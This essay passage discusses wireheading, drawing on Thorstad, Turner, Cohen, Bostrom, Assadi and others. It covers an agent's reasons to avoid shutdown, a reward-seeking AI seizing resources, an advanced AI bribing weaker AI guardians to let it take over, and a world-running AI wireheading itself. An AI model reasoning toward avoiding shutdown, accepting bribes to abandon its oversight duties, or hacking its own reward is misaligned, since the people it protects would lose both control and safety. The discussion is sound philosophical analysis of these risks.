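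Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that artificial agents would permanently disempower humanity, someone would have to show that the agents want power enough to accept that result. He thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

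Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. They considered every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Going where the agent has many states to choose from is best under at least as many arrangements as going where it has few. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state for ever, so under most arrangements it has a reason to avoid being shut down.

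Constant bliss is also a single state that nobody leaves, so the theorem might seem to show that most agents should avoid wireheading, at least if it is irreversible, because it leaves them no other options.

Thorstad's reply challenges both conclusions. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most ways of assigning rewards to the states favour going there. If we believe this, engineers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we instead suspect that a clever agent would find all the dreams much the same, then the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, and it is hard to see why the number of states should matter when the alternative is being shut down.

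Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values among these options would favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. In the same way, if a hedonist values constant bliss above everything else, the fact that agents with other values would refuse it gives the hedonist no reason to do so.

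These objections do less damage to Cohen and his colleagues' argument, because it starts from a single aim, getting as much reward as possible over a long time, rather than from a count of the aims an agent might have. Thorstad's remark about the bank is still relevant. If Ruth gave other people's lives even a small weight, she wouldn't starve them to remove a one-in-a-million risk to her pleasure, so she would stop removing risks long before Cohen's agent would.

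Thorstad also draws on *Instrumental Divergence*, in which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance. This gives some support to the idea that almost any wirehead would want to protect its position, but this bias is far weaker than a drive to use all the energy on Earth.

### Leaving defence to guardians

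Ruth might avoid most of the work by paying for guardians, human or machine, to protect her while she wireheads. Suppose they keep the annual hazard from outside threats down to 0.001. If that were the only danger, wireheading would be worth 10,000. But suppose there is also a 0.005 chance each year that the guardians turn on her or abandon her. The total hazard is then 0.006, most of it from the guardians, and wireheading is worth about 1,667.

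Investigating them carefully before she plugged in would tell her whether they were loyal at the start, but she may need them for centuries. At a failure rate of 0.005 a year, the chance that they fail her at some point in 200 years is about 63%. An active person who relies on police and doctors runs a similar risk, but can notice when they stop coming and look for others.

Cohen gives a reason to expect some guardians to be disloyal. Some people hope that moderately advanced AI systems could protect us from a much more advanced one. He thinks the more advanced system would offer to guarantee them all the maximum reward forever if they let it take over. "And why would they turn that down?" he asks. If Ruth's guardians work only for reward, an intruder could bribe them with the same thing she left them to guard.

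She would be safer with guardians whose aim was to protect her. They would refuse the bribe for the same reason a father who wants to bring up his daughter refuses the electrode. Her safety would then depend on guardians who refuse the electrode she chose. If the guardians were people, they would give up a lifetime of bliss for her sake. An egoist wouldn't mind this, but a utilitarian would have to count their loss. There would be no such loss if the guardians were machines that feel nothing.

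Ruth could also wake up from time to time to check on them, much as users of Nozick's original machine woke every two years. If she spent one month in every twenty-four awake, her average pleasure would fall from 10 to about 9.6 units a year. If her checks cut the chance of betrayal from 0.005 to 0.002, wireheading would be worth about 3,200, almost twice as much as before.

The inspections might not work well. Like the woman with the thalamic electrode, Ruth might spend her time without the device wanting only to have it back. Dishonest guardians could also prepare for her visits and choose which records she saw. She could hire a second group to watch the first, and give each group the power to wake her. This would help as long as the groups stayed independent, but the same intruder could make its offer to both.

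The model also assumes that Ruth gets nothing after a betrayal. A device that controls pleasure could perhaps also cause pain, and a helpless user couldn't switch it off. Suppose one betrayal in ten led to a century of agony at −50 units a year. Without inspections, this would reduce the value of wireheading from about 1,667 to 1,250. That is still far more than the 100 units Ruth expects from her active life, but the figures depend heavily on how often betrayal would lead to torture, which she couldn't measure in advance. She would do well to insist on a device that can't cause pain, if engineers know how to make one.

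## Competition and whether security can last

The calculations for Ruth used a fixed chance of disaster each year, which is reasonable only if the people around her stay much as they are. While she wireheads, her neighbours may grow richer, have children and invent new weapons, so a danger that was tiny when she plugged in could be serious a century later.

### Losing ground

Suppose two groups share a world and start out equal in population, wealth or energy. One grows by 2% a year, while the other wireheads and doesn't grow. After 100 years the first group is about 7.2 times its original size, so the wireheads hold about 12% of the total. After 200 years they hold less than 2%.

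A milder form of wireheading would only slow the decline. If it reduced a group's growth rate by a twentieth, from 2% a year to 1.9%, the group's share would still be almost 48% after a century, but less than 1% after 5,000 years. Gómez-Emilsson imagines wireheads who wake up full of energy and work hard, and their share might not shrink at all.

The wireheads in this calculation are as numerous and as happy at the end as they were at the start. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may run out of resources and die, or survive as an ever smaller part of a growing whole. He doubts that a slow-growing group could keep its property forever. Growth of 2% a year for a thousand years would multiply a population about 400 million times, and even a civilization spreading in every direction at the speed of light couldn't gain resources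 that fast for long. When the unclaimed resources run out, the growing group has a motive to take what the wireheads own.

Bostrom would regret the outcome even if the slower group survived, because the others would have used up space and matter that could have supported better lives. This loss matters to a utilitarian who wants the greatest total pleasure, but an egoist has no reason to mind who controls distant galaxies as long as her own stimulation continues.

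The selection argument is about which groups will become common, and it doesn't establish what anyone has reason to do. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community whose women have nine children on average. If their descendants came to outnumber everyone else's, it wouldn't follow that a couple who stopped at two had made a mistake.

Wireheads may also be rare because other people stop them. Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, compares them to counterfeiters and bank robbers, who directly take a reward that society meant people to earn. He thinks countermeasures, chiefly policing, usually keep such behaviour uncommon. Heroin addicts may steal to pay for the drug, which gives their neighbours a reason to interfere. Wireheads whose machines supplied everything they needed would give less reason, but might still be unpopular.

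### Whether enjoyment would survive

Competition threatens many activities besides wireheading. Gardening, jokes and friendship, for example, take time that a rival could spend working. Tomasik remarks that many human values are like wireheading compared with the values of a competitor that lacks them. Bostrom's essay describes two ways competition might remove nearly everything people enjoy.

Both scenarios begin with uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. In the first, uploaded people hire outside programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and rivals gradually replace them. The resulting economy could be enormously rich and capable while containing nobody who feels anything. In the second, the workers remain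 conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work, because any copy that takes an afternoon off loses its place to one that doesn't.

People today have more leisure than their ancestors. Bostrom attributes this to the economy growing faster than the population, partly because many couples want few children and partly because a baby takes about fifteen years to mature. Uploads could avoid both limits. An upload that doubled its numbers every day would have over a billion copies in a month. No welfare system could support them all, and average income would fall until most copies could barely pay for the computers they ran on.

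Bostrom doubts that play's value as a signal would protect it from competition for long. Signalling may explain why play has survived competition before. A peacock's tail is useless for finding food, but only a fit bird can maintain one, so it attracts mates. Jokes and poetry may similarly advertise a good mind. But uploads needn't court each other to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect their minds directly. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies he cites among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, in which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

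Bostrom says that no one has good grounds to rule out either scenario, though he isn't predicting them. Losing leisure also need not mean losing pleasure. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that competition might give digital workers more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. Selection would favour whichever made them work harder. If that were joy, a hedonist might be delighted with the result. There would be a great deal of pleasure but no wireheads, because the workers would get their pleasure only by doing their jobs.

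### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom considers two ways to protect minds that enjoy life. One is to try to stop joyless competitors from arising, for example by encrypting the instructions for copying a mind to prevent errors. But some people alive today would gladly copy themselves thousands of times and give up all leisure, so the competitors would be present from the start. New ones could also appear as people learned or changed their minds, unless society banned nearly all change.

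Alternatively, a government could change the incentives by taxing minds that had hired out most of their functions and using the money to subsidize those that hadn't. If only one country did this, it would become less productive than its rivals and eventually lose to them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, could make the policy last. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine or even a moral code that enforced itself. It has no outside competitors, so it can survive being inefficient.

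A system with no external threats would still have competitors inside it. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material, a strand of RNA, in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself. He repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. After 74 generations the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because strands that kept only what they needed for copying could copy themselves faster.

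The RNA had plenty of raw material and faced no outside threats, which is close to what people mean by a secure world, but the strands still competed with each other. Similarly, a civilization that had defeated every outside threat might have a minority who reproduced quickly and wanted the wireheads' energy. Bostrom's singleton would therefore have to control how its own members multiplied, as well as guard against outsiders. Sotala doubts that any such attempt would succeed.

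Even a successful singleton might not protect wireheads. Bostrom's list of enjoyments that give life meaning includes love, games, sport, parenting and philosophy, but not wireheading, so a government working from his list might tax wireheads along with the joyless workers. A government run by hedonists would presumably subsidize wireheads. Bostrom also warns that a singleton might become a permanent tyranny, which wireheads would have no way to oppose.

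### Three ways to stop competing

Assadi reaches a less restrictive conclusion than Bostrom. He uses the spread of farming as historical evidence. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers usually won fights over it. Nobody chose this result, and most people would probably have rejected it. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could each in principle prevent something similar from happening again.

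He combines them into a lower bound on the chance of a future that competition decides. If that future is inevitable whenever all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given no government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi gives no figures. Someone who put the three probabilities at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 would multiply them to get 0.21. Anyone confident that people will choose their own future would have to be confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

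Wireheads need more than an end to competition, because whatever stops competition may still depend on people who are paying attention. A world government could protect a minority of wireheads, but not if everyone, including its own officials, were a wirehead. Machines might replace the officials, and Assadi thinks advanced AI systems could keep a civilization's values unchanged by correcting errors and restoring earlier versions of themselves. But Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, point out that an AI running the world might find a way to wirehead itself and stop working. Medical implants would then fail, along with everything else the AI controlled.

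Coordination is less suitable for wireheads. Assadi's example is the Turkish fishing community of Alanya, which prevented overfishing in the 1970s without relying on the state. The fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They also monitored compliance themselves. A fisher who stayed at home in bliss could not have done this, and if most of them had stayed at home, anyone could have cheated. Software could take over the inspections, although Assadi describes a contest won by a treaty-inspection program that would give a false positive for an object containing very little nuclear material.

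A strong defensive advantage seems best for a group of wireheads, because they could ignore their neighbours whether or not the neighbours cooperated. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because nobody could reach them. Their isolation ended when other people built better ships. The islanders had done nothing to make themselves less safe and couldn't have seen the change coming.

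The expansion of the universe might eventually provide more reliable security. It should separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them, though not for tens of billions of years. Assadi mentions the idea that a group could compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe, and only then turn to what it valued. This resembles Ruth's plan to work on shelters before plugging in. But over such a long time, competition may change what the group wants, and its members might no longer care about pleasure by the time they are safe.

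### When safety is what people stop maintaining

The danger discussed so far comes from rivals who don't wirehead. A civilization might also make itself so safe and comfortable that its members stop maintaining what keeps it safe.

Suppose a secure city of a million people needs 100,000 of them awake to maintain its defences. Everyone starts awake, and every ten years a fifth of those still awake plug in for good. Ignoring births and deaths, about 107,000 people are awake after a century. Ten years later there are about 86,000, and the defences begin to fail.

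Each of these people may have judged her own situation correctly. A woman who plugs in while 800,000 others are awake makes almost no difference to the city's safety, and she may be right that nothing she could do would improve it. Premise 4 of the case for wireheading, that nothing remains to secure, is roughly true for each person but false for the city, because its people can together prevent the collapse by staying awake. A woman who expected to live for centuries would have a good reason to vote for a limit on the number of wireheads, even if she hoped to be one of them.

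Turchin and Denkenberger describe how wireheading might begin. Implanting a deep brain electrode now costs $30,000 to $50,000 and carries about a 3% risk of bleeding in the brain, so few people would do it for fun. They expect later methods to be cheaper and safer. If many people already had implants for medical reasons, wireheading might require only a change of settings. People without jobs who lived on a basic income would have time to try it. Sotala imagines a gradual start, in which someone who has had a bad day adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. After that change, a little more seems harmless to her.

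The danger of wireheading depends partly on how quickly it does harm. If wireheads died within a week, everyone else would see the danger and stay away. If the harm took many generations, society would have time to develop rules and customs, as it has with alcohol. Turchin and Denkenberger are most worried about a technique that spreads widely before anyone recognizes what it does. They find that no addiction has ever caused a global catastrophe, which is fairly reassuring. They consider it very unlikely that wireheading alone would cause human extinction, since people differ and wouldn't all do the same thing at once, but it could contribute to a collapse that also had other causes.

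They also mention the more exotic possibility that gut bacteria engineered to produce a euphoric drug could escape and spread. Infected people would feel wonderful and might be happy to pass the bacteria on, so refusing to wirehead might not be enough to avoid it.

### Why nobody has seen any aliens

The galaxy has billions of stars, many much older than the sun, yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilization. Some writers have proposed wireheading as the solution to this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox. According to The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*, the Polish author Stanisław Lem suggested in 1964 that technological civilizations might seal themselves inside simulations built for pleasure. In 1971, the biologist Gunther Stent told a conference on extraterrestrial life that civilizations collapse inwards into meditation and intoxication, and he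 thought the hippies might be an early sign of this.

The main objection to the wireheading explanation is that a single group that abstained could fill the sky with visible activity. Suppose ten billion aliens wirehead and only a thousand refuse. If the thousand grow by 2% a year, they will number ten billion after about 814 years, a very short time in a galaxy's history. Turchin and Denkenberger raise the explanation and make roughly this objection to it. They argue that some individuals would be especially reluctant to stimulate themselves, just as most people today have no interest in trying opiates, and that natural selection would favour them.

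The explanation also has to work for nearly every civilization. If each of a thousand civilizations had a 99% chance of wireheading completely, and their fates were independent, the chance that none escaped would be about 1 in 23,000. A defender could reply that their fates aren't independent because the same technology would appeal to all of them, that a singleton might force all its members to wirehead, or that a civilization might collapse before its abstainers had time to recover. Each of these could explain why a few planets are silent, but it is much harder to believe that one of them happened everywhere.

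Wireheads might not be silent anyway. Tyler notes that a pleasurable state may take effort to maintain, and Cohen's reward-seeking agent would use as much energy as it could to protect its reward. Such an agent would probably be more visible than a civilization content to live modestly. Wireheading can therefore explain the silence only if wireheads are passive as well as common.

There may be very few civilizations. Bostrom points out that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligent life is common, because we would find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved even if it had failed to evolve on nearly all the others. Moynihan and Sandberg argue in The Conversation that the idea of civilizations giving themselves over to pleasure is so old and persistent that it may be a preconception. Stent cited hippies as evidence for it, and people now cite social media and fast food.

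### A choice that nobody can undo

A civilization that has detected no rivals isn't necessarily safe, since a rival might be too distant or too young to have been noticed. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that even a civilization that has solved competition at home will face it again whenever it meets another one. A world government on Earth, for example, might still have to compete with many larger civilizations.

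Like other threats, unknown rivals are a reason not to wirehead only if staying alert would help. A civilization a million years ahead of ours could probably do what it liked with us whether we wireheaded or not. A rival only slightly stronger than us is a better reason not to wirehead, because preparation might decide the outcome.

Wireheading may be hard to reverse once rivals appear. Cannon thinks people can make a real choice about wireheading only before they first try it, because afterwards they will almost certainly want to continue. Bostrom suggests that someone making a risky change to her own mind could partly protect herself by letting people she trusts undo it if they judge that she wouldn't have approved of it beforehand. An upload could even appoint an unchanged copy of herself. The same arrangement would let a civilization stop wireheading when it had to, if the people keeping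 watch were reliable.

An example with invented figures shows when such an arrangement would be worth having. A hedonistic civilization can stay active, which is worth 100 units whether or not a rival comes, or it can use one of two devices. The permanent device is worth 1,000 units if no rival ever comes and nothing if one does. The reversible device is slightly less pleasant because it has to let people wake, so it is worth 950 if no rival comes. It is worth 300 if one does, because the civilization has a chance to defend itself.

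The permanent device beats staying active unless the chance of a rival is above 90%, so an irreversible choice can be rational even when the danger is considerable. It beats the reversible device only if the chance is below one in seven. But nobody knows the chance of a rival. Astronomers could search for a thousand years first, a short delay if the bliss might last for millions, but they would see a star 10,000 light years away as it was 10,000 years ago. A civilization that couldn't settle on a probability would have some reason to choose the reversible device. That choice would leave it at most 50 units worse off than the permanent device would, while choosing the permanent device could leave it 300 units worse off.

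A society could also let individuals plug in irreversibly without doing so as a whole. Suppose people in the city of a million live for 300 years, and each spends the first 30 awake, looking after the defences, before plugging in for good. If births keep pace with deaths, about 100,000 people are always awake, which is as many as the city needs, and nobody has to leave the device to take a turn. The young would have to avoid trying it early, though, because if Cannon is right, those who tried it once would probably never return to work.
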